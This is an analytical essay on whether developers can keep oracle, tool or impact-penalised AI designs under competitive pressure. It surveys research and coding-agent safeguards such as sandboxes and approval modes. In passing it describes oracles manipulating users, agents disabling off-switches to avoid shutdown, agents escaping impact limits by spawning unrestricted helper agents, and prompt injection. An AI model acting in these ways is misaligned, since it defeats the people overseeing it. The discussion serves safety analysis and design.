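# Competitive pressure on developers who restrict AI to oracle or low-impact designs

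## Oracles, low-impact agents and the argument from competition

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe limit what a system may do. A developer might build a system that only answers questions, or one that works out options and leaves a person to act on them. The developer might also let the system act by itself but penalise it for changing the world more than its task requires. Here, a "restriction" means any such limit that a developer adopts for safety. Researchers proposed these restrictions mostly with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains, including new ones.

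The standard objection to oracle and low-impact designs is that unrestricted systems are worth more, so a developer who accepts a restriction while rivals do not will lose customers or strategic position, and will either drop the restriction or become irrelevant. Because this objection has little to do with engineering, this section assumes that each restriction works technically, so that a system meant only to answer questions does nothing else. The remaining question is whether any developer would keep the restriction while others sell less restricted systems.

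### Oracles and tools

An agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps without a person carrying out each one. In a self-driving car, for example, the passenger names a destination, and the car steers, brakes and changes lanes until it gets there. A far more capable agent is risky because its goal may be subtly wrong and nobody checks its actions before they take effect.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the Oracle AI, a system that affects the world only by answering questions. (The name came from Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate.) A chat assistant with no connection to the web, files or other programs comes close. Someone can ask it how to fill in a tax form, then decide whether to follow its answer. The system can't act directly by moving money,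 placing an order or copying itself to another machine, but it can still give bad advice. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of safety proposals, gives the example of an oracle whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible as fast as possible, and which could therefore manipulate people into asking it easy ones.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed Tool AI in 2012 while explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the theory of safe AGI. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 conversation between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn. A Tool AI computes and displays options for a person to act on, and does not act itself. Karnofsky's example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was Google Maps, which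 considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. A self-driving car that used the same calculation to choose and follow a route would be an agent.

Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in a single instruction. Both first calculate, from an existing data set D, the action A that would maximise some parameter P. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions scored well, whereas an agent executes A. Karnofsky thought programmers can separate the two steps in most or all modern software, and he suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself involves scoring options before acting on any of them. If that is right, a developer can build an intelligent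 system that does not execute the actions it identifies.

He wanted to remove the danger of deception, among other dangers. A tool of this kind has no overall aim to advance, so it has no reason to mislead the person who reads its output, and that person can inspect the reasoning before acting on it. Oracles, as he understood the Singularity Institute's discussions of them, were agents with goals of their own, which their builders would either confine by force or design very carefully to be helpful. The distinction matters a good deal for safety but much less for competition, because oracles and tools both only produce output, and the customer still needs someone to spend time acting on it.

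The same separability makes a tool easy to convert into an agent. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the passage, observed that whoever has the technology for a tool AGI also has it for an agent AGI, and that people already want agents. On Karnofsky's description, a developer that had sold a tool for years would still be only one step of the program away from selling an agent.

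### Low-impact agents

A low-impact agent does act by itself. Its designers restrict how far its effects may spread. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, began with goals that sound harmless. A weak system with the goal of filtering spam from an account will sort messages. A very powerful one could satisfy the same goal by shutting down the internet, and one with the goal of curing a person's cancer could kill the patient, which destroys the cancer cells too. Designers can add prohibitions to the goal, but the list has to grow as the system gets stronger. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed to penalise large effects of any kind:

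U = u − μR

The term u measures performance on the task, such as the number of messages correctly filtered. R measures how far the world departs from one in which the system was never switched on, and μ sets how heavily that departure counts. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u at a level the system can easily approach but leave R uncapped, so no gain on the task can outweigh an enormous side effect. If the penalty works, the powerful spam filter catches a few more messages and leaves everything else roughly as it was.

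*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) connects low-impact AI to Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle of how to make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Producing the strawberries takes great power, and the requirement to do nothing else is the low-impact part.

A low-impact agent acts by itself, so it avoids the delay that oracles and tools impose. It is less useful for tasks whose whole value lies in a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet is a very large effect. They suggest having two AIs each supply one coordinate on the assumption that the other is switched off, but someone has to design an arrangement like that for each large effect they want. A company trying to overturn a market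 would face the same difficulty.

μ is also hard to set. If it is very high, the agent does nothing. The designers can lower it until the agent becomes useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range between useless and dangerous may be tiny. It may not exist if the mere news that an AI has done something counts as a big effect. Naiff and Goel note that designers can err on the safe side by overstating impact, but that the agent then loses some of its capability. So the developers who take the restriction most seriously would tend to lose the most capability.

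### The temptation to lift a restriction

Sotala and Yampolskiy stated an early, general version of the competitive objection. They wrote that a free-acting system could serve its creators better than a constrained one, which makes it less likely that everyone will adopt constraints. They also expected the owners of an oracle to face many temptations to turn it into an agent.

Sotala and Yampolskiy take their main cases from finance and war. High-frequency trading programs decide within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to vet each trade, and even traders with longer horizons gain from being faster than their competitors. In weapons, they cite the US military's aim of moving operators from "in the loop", where a person orders each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and intervenes if something goes wrong. Some missile-defence systems already gave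 the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy generalise from these cases to any broad domain that combines high stakes, an adversary and a need to act rapidly, and they name corporate management and fraud detection as candidates. They argue that those whose opponents hand more control to AI may have little choice but to do the same.

The trading case is good evidence that when milliseconds decide who profits, people stop requiring human approval before each action. It is much weaker evidence about slower work. A chemist who spends a day reading an oracle's answer before starting a two-year trial loses almost no time. Sotala and Yampolskiy also concede that the defence systems they describe are more automatic than autonomous, because they run pre-programmed sequences in structured settings. Their claim about oracles is a forecast based on incentives,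 and they don't estimate how much an owner would gain by freeing one.

Restrictions can also weaken gradually without anyone deciding to lift them. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe APACHE, an expert system that gives doctors medical advice. As doctors come to trust it, they may follow its recommendations routinely and find them difficult to challenge. Sotala and Yampolskiy make the same point about robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. Once soldiers fire wherever the robot points, giving the robot its own weapon only removes a formality. By that stage human approval slows the process and adds hardly any safety, so a manager looking for savings has a reason to remove it.

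Karnofsky had already heard a version of this objection from people who told him that humans would probably choose to build agents in order to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He replied that a programmer who did so would be setting aside ordinary caution out of shortsighted greed, and would be unlikely to slow down to apply the Singularity Institute's safety theory either. He thought the appropriate remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This partly answers the Institute but does little to defend tool AI. The incentive to build agents remains, and his remedy constrains every developer, which is nearly what the objection implies is needed. He also assumes that the defector is reckless, which doesn't describe a developer who sincerely believes that its agent is safe enough and sees a rival about to release one.

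The restriction can fail even if the developer never gives in to competitive pressure. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, pointed out that a group of cautious researchers may contain its AI successfully and still achieve little if another group later builds one and frees it on purpose. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists economic benefit or competitive pressure as the first motive for doing so, followed by criminal or terrorist motives and ethical or philosophical ones. Binding every commercial rival to the restriction would not remove those other motives.

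### The argument and what tests it

An invented case helps separate the parts of the argument. A firm sells bookkeeping software that proposes entries for 1,000 invoices overnight, and a clerk must then approve each one. At 30 seconds per entry, this takes the clerk a little over eight hours. A rival sells an agent that posts the entries itself. The argument from competition has four premises and a conclusion.

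1. Restricted systems forgo value. The performance gap is the difference in value between an unrestricted system and a restricted one built with the same resources. In the bookkeeping case it is the clerk's day, minus whatever the clerk's corrections are worth. To test this premise, one has to find the points in a task where the restriction costs something, and then measure the cost by having the same model do the task with and without it.

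2. Rivals can capture that value. They need a system of comparable ability and the freedom to sell it. The test is a judgement about the market and about strategy: how far behind the rivals are, and whether customers or states would in fact turn to them.

3. The loss is large enough to matter. A gap on tasks is not yet a loss to the developer. The bookkeeping firm's customers may employ the clerk anyway, or their auditors may insist on approval. Testing this premise means converting the gap into growth, revenue and strategic position, and the conversion can go either way. A small gap may cost nothing in one market and everything in a market where the leader takes nearly all the sales.

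4. Developers respond to such losses by loosening the restriction. Two kinds of evidence bear on this. One is the race model, a mathematical game in which developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first. The other is the record of what developers have done when a rival moved ahead.

5. So unilateral restraint, a restriction or slowdown that one developer adopts while rivals do not, fails, and only a binding agreement holds. A binding agreement is a common rule between states, with checks on compliance and penalties for breach. The test here is whether anything cheaper would do, and whether states could check that the others were complying.

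Premise 1 is easy to grant for at least some tasks, but granting it settles very little. In the comments under the repost of Karnofsky's passage, one reader argued that people will build agents because they build whatever they know to be possible, as they built the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has built a cobalt bomb or a nuclear weapon able to crack a planet. The first reader then gave a better argument, that a planet-cracking weapon could benefit no one, while AI offers a reward people regard as priceless. On that view, the pressure comes from what the builder stands to gain, so it should vary from one restriction to another. A rule that makes a bookkeeping firm's customers lose eight hours a night is under far more pressure than one that makes a chemist lose a day in two years.

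If premises 1 to 4 are true, a developer acting alone will not keep to a restricted design, but it doesn't follow that only a treaty will work. If all the serious rivals answer to one government, its law can impose the same limit on all of them. If a better design shrinks the performance gap, premise 3 may fail and the developer may need no rule at all. The case for going beyond national law depends on the possibility of a capable rival abroad. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who generally favour regulation, take that possibility seriously. They say one country's refusal to cooperate might be enough for catastrophe, and limits on research in some countries might even give the others a reason to speed up.

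## Specifying what the restriction forbids

Nobody can test the first premise, that restricted systems forgo value, until the developer specifies exactly what its system may not do, because different restricted designs give up very different amounts of value. The bookkeeping software firm could choose any of the five designs below, listed from strictest to loosest.

| Restriction | What the system may do | What happens to the 1,000 invoices |
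|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | Reply to what someone types | The clerk pastes in each invoice, reads the answer and types the entry |
| Answers plus read-only lookups | Also read files, records or web pages | The system reads every invoice and lists 1,000 entries, which the clerk then enters |
| Actions with human approval | Act once a person accepts each action | The system posts each entry after the clerk accepts it, which takes a little over eight hours |
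| Free action inside a closed environment | Act without asking, within a sealed-off workspace | The system fills in a copy of the ledger overnight, and someone decides in the morning whether to use it |
| Free action with an impact penalty | Act anywhere, but lose reward for side effects | The system posts to the real ledger and leaves undone whatever it scores as too disruptive |

The order follows how much the system does before a person looks at the result. It is rough because it mixes what the system can technically do with when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, treats these separately. A system that needs approval for everything can still wire money abroad if the clerk clicks "accept", while one in a closed environment can't wire money at all, even though it never asks for approval.

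### Text answers only

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a strict version of the restriction, in which the system is confined, has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that a language model answering questions is an agent whose actions are pieces of text. Its answers can still manipulate people, so a developer can limit them to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and reset the system after each run so that it can't carry a plan from one question to the next. Users then have to ask more questions to learn the same amount.

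Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out two designs and the questions each can handle. In the first, the counterfactual oracle, an automatic system occasionally hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. If I equals 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and R scores accuracy, the oracle's reward is

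R′ = I × R

The oracle earns nothing in any case where a person reads what it wrote, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating the reader.

This design limits what people can usefully ask. To find out whether a medical treatment works, the developer must be ready to run the trial whenever the answer stays hidden. The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, so its forecast is wrong for anything the prediction influences. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, where published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 once the oracle had publicly predicted 6. The error fell to zero only for hidden forecasts.

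The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a list of answers that the developer considers safe. It can name the stock likely to do best next week or recommend a research project, though scoring the recommendation may require funding both that project and a randomly chosen one. A developer that trusts no message above 5 bits can't safely choose among 1,024 answers by asking two oracles for 5 bits each, unless it can check each half separately, because the two halves might be harmless alone but dangerous together.

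An ordinary text-only system, without these extra precautions, keeps most of its value where customers pay for knowledge and act on it slowly, as the chemist with the two-year trial does. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations without acting on the world, would serve similar customers. The text-only system loses the most value where the work consists of many small steps. It also has an advantage for a developer who hopes that rivals will accept the same limit. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* observes that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI, but would all describe a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

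### Answers plus read-only lookups

If the system can read the customer's material, the customer doesn't have to find it and paste it in. In its read-only mode, Codex reads files and answers questions, but needs approval to edit anything, run a command or use the network. The customer still gets the analysis but has to carry out every step it recommends.

A "read-only" restriction should specify whether the AI may request live web pages, because the address it requests can carry data to whoever runs the server. By default, OpenAI has Codex search a stored index of web results instead of live pages, partly to reduce the risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a page for the agent to follow. The customer misses any changes since OpenAI stored the page, such as a new price.

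It is also hard to specify which commands a restricted AI may run. *Permission modes*, from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but ordinarily doesn't edit source code until the user approves the plan. This is close to a Tool AI, but some commands change things, so a person or a second model has to check whether each doubtful command is safe to run.

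### Actions with human approval

Requiring human approval barely limits what a system can do, since the system may take any action that a person will accept. But the customer loses time and has to stay nearby. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a user who has to approve every file change and command can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic also reports that users accept 93% of the prompts, though that figure doesn't show how many of the accepted actions they read closely.

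Two products that "require approval" can differ greatly in how much that requirement slows work. In its usual setting, Codex edits files in its own workspace freely and asks only before editing files elsewhere or using the network. In a stricter setting, it asks before running any command outside a set known to be safe. Codex always asks before using an outside tool labeled "destructive", so the rule depends partly on whether the tool's maker applied the label.

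The specification must also identify who approves each action. Human approval means that a person accepts each action before the system carries it out. Both companies let a second model review actions in place of the user, and Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions that way by default. Model review is faster, but it is a different restriction from human approval.

### Free action inside a closed environment

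A closed environment, or sandbox, lets the agent work at full speed where its mistakes do little harm. The cloud version of Codex runs in an isolated container, which can use the network and passwords while it installs the software it needs. Before the agent starts work, OpenAI removes the passwords and, unless the customer chooses otherwise, cuts off the network. The agent can then write a program, test it and fix it for hours without asking anyone for permission.

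Customers can't use a sandboxed AI for any task that requires acting outside the sandbox, such as paying a supplier or answering an email. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The burden therefore grows with the number of outside systems a job uses.

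Developers respond by allowing exceptions to the restriction. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes the company's rules for its own use of the agent: Codex may reach expected destinations, can't reach blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. A specification has to list such exceptions. If the bookkeeping firm puts its customers' banks on the permitted list, calling the agent "closed" no longer rules out the most dangerous thing it could do.

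### Free action with an impact penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the impact penalty the same shape as Armstrong and Levinstein's formula:

total reward = r − λ × d

Here r is the task reward, d is the departure from a chosen baseline, and λ is the weight that Armstrong and Levinstein call μ and Krakovna and colleagues call β. An agent crossing a room won't walk through a vase to save a second, because the penalty outweighs the gain, but an agent making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however large the reward.

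The designers have to choose all three of d, the baseline and λ, and each choice affects what the customer gets.

Measuring an AI's impact by the amount of physical change it causes doesn't work. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument that an AI might notice it had nudged the Earth slightly, which would shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing everyone would count as a trivial change compared with moving that much mass. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising the AI if switching it on alters their likely values. The choice of quantities determines which businesses the restriction hurts. For example, an agent that trades heavily in Shanghai would be penalised for moving prices there.

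Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to reach other goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal, counting later rewards a little less, if it took action a in situation s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty adds up the differences over all the goals:

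Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task and Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the agent's total ability to reach the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Breaking a vase hurts every goal that involves vases, so it attracts a penalty even if no designer thought of vases. In one of their tests on small grid maps, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

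Because of the absolute value bars in the formula, the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind, since an agent that avoids being switched off can pursue more goals than one that accepts it, and a penalty on losses alone would never discourage that. In their shutdown test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the off-switch, so the best outcome was for it to leave the switch alone and its task unfinished, which a customer might well call a failure. The formula also penalizes the agent for acquiring money, access or computing power, even when that is its job.

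Naiff and Goel explain that an agent forbidden to increase its own abilities can get around the restriction by building a second agent without that limit or by persuading a person to do the work. The specification therefore has to cover what such helpers do.

The simplest baseline for measuring an agent's impact is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a problem with this baseline using the example of a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was, because the customer can't undo eating the sushi.

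A second choice for the comparison is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Suppose the belt is carrying a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the agent lifts it off, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt to match that outcome. The vase then breaks, even though the customer paid to have it rescued.

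Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized only once for lifting the vase and has no reason to undo its work. This comparison can miss delayed effects, since a vase put on the belt is still intact a moment later. The designers therefore simulate some way ahead and compare the results of acting and doing nothing. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. In Naiff and Goel's example, a self-driving car entering a bend crashes if it does nothing.

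In Turner and colleagues' five test maps, the version that used this last baseline and simulated ahead got the best outcome every time. When they changed only the baseline, the agent either interfered with a moving pallet it should have left alone or put the rescued vase back. These toy environments provide little evidence about a commercial agent's costs, but they show that two systems with the same λ and the same measure can behave quite differently.

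**The weight λ.** Suppose the bookkeeping agent has two plans for tidying up a customer's accounts. Plan A reorganises the whole ledger and is worth 10, with an impact of 4. Plan B corrects entries within the existing ledger and is worth 6, with an impact of 1. The agent compares scores of 10 − 4λ for plan A, 6 − λ for plan B and 0 for doing nothing.

| λ | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | What the agent does |
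|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Plan A |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Plan A |
| 4/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | Either |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Plan B |
| 7 | −18 | −1 | Nothing |

The agent switches to plan B once λ exceeds 4/3. The developer then loses 4 of the original 10 in value, or 40%, and the impact falls by three quarters. Below 4/3, the penalty doesn't change the agent's plan, so the developer loses no value. Above 6, the agent does no work.

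The loss of usefulness therefore comes in jumps, whose locations depend on which plans exist. Without plan B, the agent would do nothing for any λ above 2.5 and carry out plan A for any λ below it. A developer who started high and lowered λ carefully would go straight from a useless agent to the full impact of plan A. Armstrong and Levinstein warned of this danger when they said the safe range might be tiny.

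A value of λ also means little without its units. If the developer multiplies all the task rewards by ten, it must multiply λ by ten to get the same behaviour. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by Scale, which gives λ a more definite meaning in their tests. Reaching the goal earns 1 but ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue no other goal. The penalty before division then equals Scale, so the agent nets 1 − λ. It gains 0.33 by finishing if λ is 0.67, and never finishes if λ is above 1.

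In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have the developer specify a tolerable rate of violations instead of a value for λ. The system adjusts λ as it runs, raising it after a violation and lowering it after safe actions. They prove that the agent always falls back on its cautious default once λ exceeds some threshold.

Low-impact methods for today's language-model agents often work differently. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards outside the model. One gives each action only the permissions it needs, and another blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A direct penalty has a drawback here too. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), penalising harmful favours between agents also reduced the number of favours they did. A vendor that advertises a "low-impact" agent could mean any of these methods.

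### Work that needs a large impact

The value of a vaccination campaign lies in the change itself, so no setting of the penalty weight λ keeps the benefit while making the campaign low-impact. If each person reached adds 2 to the value and 1 to the measured impact, the agent's score is (2 − λ) times the number of people reached. The agent reaches as many people as it can if λ is below 2, and nobody if λ is above 2. Capping the reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, would limit how many people get the vaccine, but the cap would determine that number and λ would determine only whether the campaign happens.

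To get around this, Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the wanted effect from the penalty, and they describe several ways to do so. They observe that people can often describe the large effect they want much better than all the ones they fear.

The simplest option is to exempt the AI's message from the impact penalty. A backup device sends a random message if the AI happens to be off. The penalty then compares worlds with the same message, one with the AI on and one with it off, so the AI is penalized for any influence it has by other routes but not for the message's contents. The result is something like an oracle, with the same risk that its answers manipulate people.

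A developer can also exempt a particular result from the low-impact restriction. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and its owners promise a public announcement if that stock beats all the others. If the AI is off, a random device picks instead, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The AI must keep its impact low on the assumption that the announcement happens, so a world where its advice succeeds should look like one where a random pick succeeded. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump". It makes a possible success far more likely, but they want the success to have had a reasonable chance without the AI. The method therefore suits choosing among known options better than inventing a drug that nobody would have found by luck.

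"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes a scheme in which two AIs, each penalized for its impact on the world, supply one coordinate each to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each AI assumes that the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to change almost nothing. The penalty therefore doesn't deter either AI from giving the correct coordinate. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working. It requires a task that splits into parts that are useless alone, and AIs that stay unaware of one another.

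All of these are only proposals. A rival selling an ordinary agent doesn't have to pay to design such exemptions, so the performance gap should include that cost as well as any loss in output. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. This matters for a commercial product, which might run as a million copies.

### What the specification must state

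A restriction can apply to the model, the product or the scaffold, which is the ordinary software that feeds the model inputs, runs tools and carries out its outputs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that developers can turn essentially any type of AGI into an oracle by constraining its interaction with the world, so the restriction may lie entirely in the scaffold. The developer can then sell the same model as an oracle in one product and as an agent in another. If the restriction covers only the product, a customer with direct access to the model may be able to build the missing scaffold.

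Training the limit into the model affects every product built on it, and is likely to lose the developer the most sales. Leaving the choice to customers loses the fewest, because those who dislike the limit can switch it off. Codex has a single setting that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, though OpenAI advises against using it. An organisation can still restrict its own staff. OpenAI allows its staff only two of the sandbox modes, and Claude Code's administrators can disable review by a second model.

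Before anyone estimates what a restriction costs, its specification should answer these questions:

1. What may the system put out: free text, a fixed list of answers, or actions?
2. What may it read, and does that include live sources?
3. Which actions need approval, and does a person or a model give it?
4. If the environment is closed, which outside connections remain, and who carries the results out?
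5. If there is an impact penalty, what are the measure, the baseline and λ, and in what units is the task reward?
6. Which effects are exempt from the penalty?
7. Does the limit apply to each copy separately or to all of them together, and does it cover other agents that the system creates or instructs?
8. Does it bind the model, the product or the customer, and who can lift it?

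## Finding where a restricted system loses value

Once a developer has a specification, they can follow a job step by step and look for points where an unrestricted system would do better. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect such points. Gwern argues that people who approve or carry out a system's suggestions slow it down, so customers will prefer a system that acts by itself. Gwern also argues that a system becomes more intelligent when it can choose its own data, computation, tools and experiments, so an agent will beat a tool even at answering questions. The second argument matters more for the chemist with the two-year trial, who can easily wait a day for an answer but would suffer from a worse one.

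### Delay from human review

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up a growing share of the total time, so each further improvement helps less. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, no improvement in the machine can make the decision more than twice as fast.

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes of machine time and then 6 minutes of human review. A system without review is 1.1 times as fast, and many firms would accept that difference to have someone catch the errors. But the machine will get faster, and the difference will grow if review doesn't speed up as much.

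| Speed of the machine | Time with review | Time without review | Advantage of the unreviewed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 66 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.1 times as fast |
| 10 times faster | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 times as fast |
| 100 times faster | 6.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 11 times as fast |

If the machine speeds up by a factor of k, the unreviewed system is 1 + k/10 times as fast as the reviewed one. Review also becomes a larger share of the cost as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends hold, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. At the fourfold rate, a job that costs $60 in computing and $6 in review would cost $6.94 after three years, $6 of it for review. Genewein and colleagues also expect the tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate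 those too.

The loss may be smaller than the ratios suggest. Review adds six minutes per job in every row of the table, and only the number of jobs the customer could otherwise run changes. A firm that needs one job a month saves six minutes a month by dropping review, however fast the machine is. But at 100 times today's speed, one machine finishes 100 jobs an hour and one reviewer clears 10, so a firm with unlimited work needs ten reviewers per machine. Hiring them would let review keep up with the machine, but each job would still wait six minutes.

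All of this assumes that review time stays fixed. It could fall if other software points the reviewer to the doubtful parts. If review sped up as much as the machine did, the unreviewed system would stay 1.1 times as fast as the reviewed one. Review time could also rise if customers use faster machines for bigger jobs. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that moved a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and a reviewer could not read that much code in six minutes. Review time could also fall because reviewers stop reading, as doctors may once they trust a system like APACHE. The restriction would then take away little of the system's value, but it would also provide little protection.

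Slow steps outside the computer shrink the advantage of skipping review. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where a machine can often check a candidate immediately at almost no cost. If the job above also includes a three-day laboratory test, review adds only about 0.1% to the total time, even with the machine 100 times faster. Scientists add almost no delay by choosing which experiments to pursue while AI keeps comparing hypotheses with the latest results, a way of working that Zitnik describes.

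Pausing a mathematical search for approval after each of a million candidates would make the method useless. The developer could instead let the search run in a closed environment with an automatic checker, and show people only the candidates that pass. The system's usefulness therefore depends heavily on where in the job the specification requires approval.

Human reviewers affect quality as well as speed, and their effect on quality can go from good to bad. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters added a great deal by picking among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, the humans' own mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings. Human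 review therefore improved play for years and then made it worse, even apart from the delay. The change is quick to spot in chess because every game has an undisputed result. A bookkeeping firm that discovers its errors at the annual audit would take much longer to notice that its clerk's review had begun to do more harm than good.

Gwern also cites aviation, where human error now causes most accidents, and says it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer overall. That evidence is weaker because accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevent.

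These examples rest on the view that customers would rather be driven to their destination than get good advice about the route. Gwern grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the worry that many copies of an agent could fail together may slow the adoption of agents or stop it in places, but expects the competitive pressure to persist.

### Choosing data, computation, tools and experiments

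Gwern's argument about intelligence starts with the many decisions that learning involves, such as which example to study next and how long to think about it. A system that makes these decisions well gets more out of the same resources.

In active learning, the system picks the examples that people then label for it, which can greatly reduce the number it needs. On one toy problem that Gwern cites, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose that doses between 0 and 1 are safe up to some unknown threshold, and each test shows whether one dose is safe. Finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 tests at random doses. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time and needs 10 tests, so at one test a day it finishes in 10 days instead of nearly three years.

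Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict moves from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Programs that learn only from human games can also respond badly to very poor strategies, because no human in the records tried them.

But many of the choices that Gwern lists take place inside a computer, and an oracle or tool restriction needn't forbid them.

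| What the system chooses | Example | Effect of the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a question to work on, and for how long | Attention mechanisms; spending more steps on harder problems | All five designs allow it |
| Which stored examples to learn from, and with what settings | Automatic tuning during training | All five allow it, since it happens before any customer uses the system |
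| Which practice games or simulations to run | AlphaGo's self-play | All allow it in training; a text-only system can't do it during a customer's job |
| What to look up | Querying a search engine or database | Text-only systems can't |
| What to measure in the outside world | Adaptive experiments | Needs a person to run or approve the test, unless the only limit is an impact penalty |

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Gwern draws. An oracle with no limit on computing time has no obvious disadvantage in proving a theorem from stated axioms, but it is at a disadvantage when the answer depends on information that it lacks and an agent could fetch.

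Even then, a person can fetch the information. The oracle names a dose, the chemist tests it and reports back, and after ten rounds they have the threshold. The oracle still chose its own data and lost only the time the chemist took to pass messages. For jobs like this, the argument about intelligence reduces to the argument about delay. The loss is small when the rounds are few and slow, but overwhelming when learning takes millions of attempts. Gwern's example is a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so the system has to try a movement, see what happened and adjust, far more often than any person could relay.

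Gwern admits that the extra choices make a system harder to build, can require much more computation to train, and may increase or reduce the amount of data it needs. Gwern expects the advantage to outweigh the drawbacks, and probably to grow, as hardware and datasets get larger and tasks get harder. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's own reading list, argues instead that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

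### An agent can always choose not to act

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can decline to take any action besides communicating. Where action is unhelpful, the agent does as well as the tool, and where action helps, it does better. If T is the set of ways a tool could behave, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) is the value of behaving in way π, then

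max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T

The inequality is correct because adding options to a list can't make the best option on it worse. Gwern says that for this to hold in real systems, the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from its exploration.

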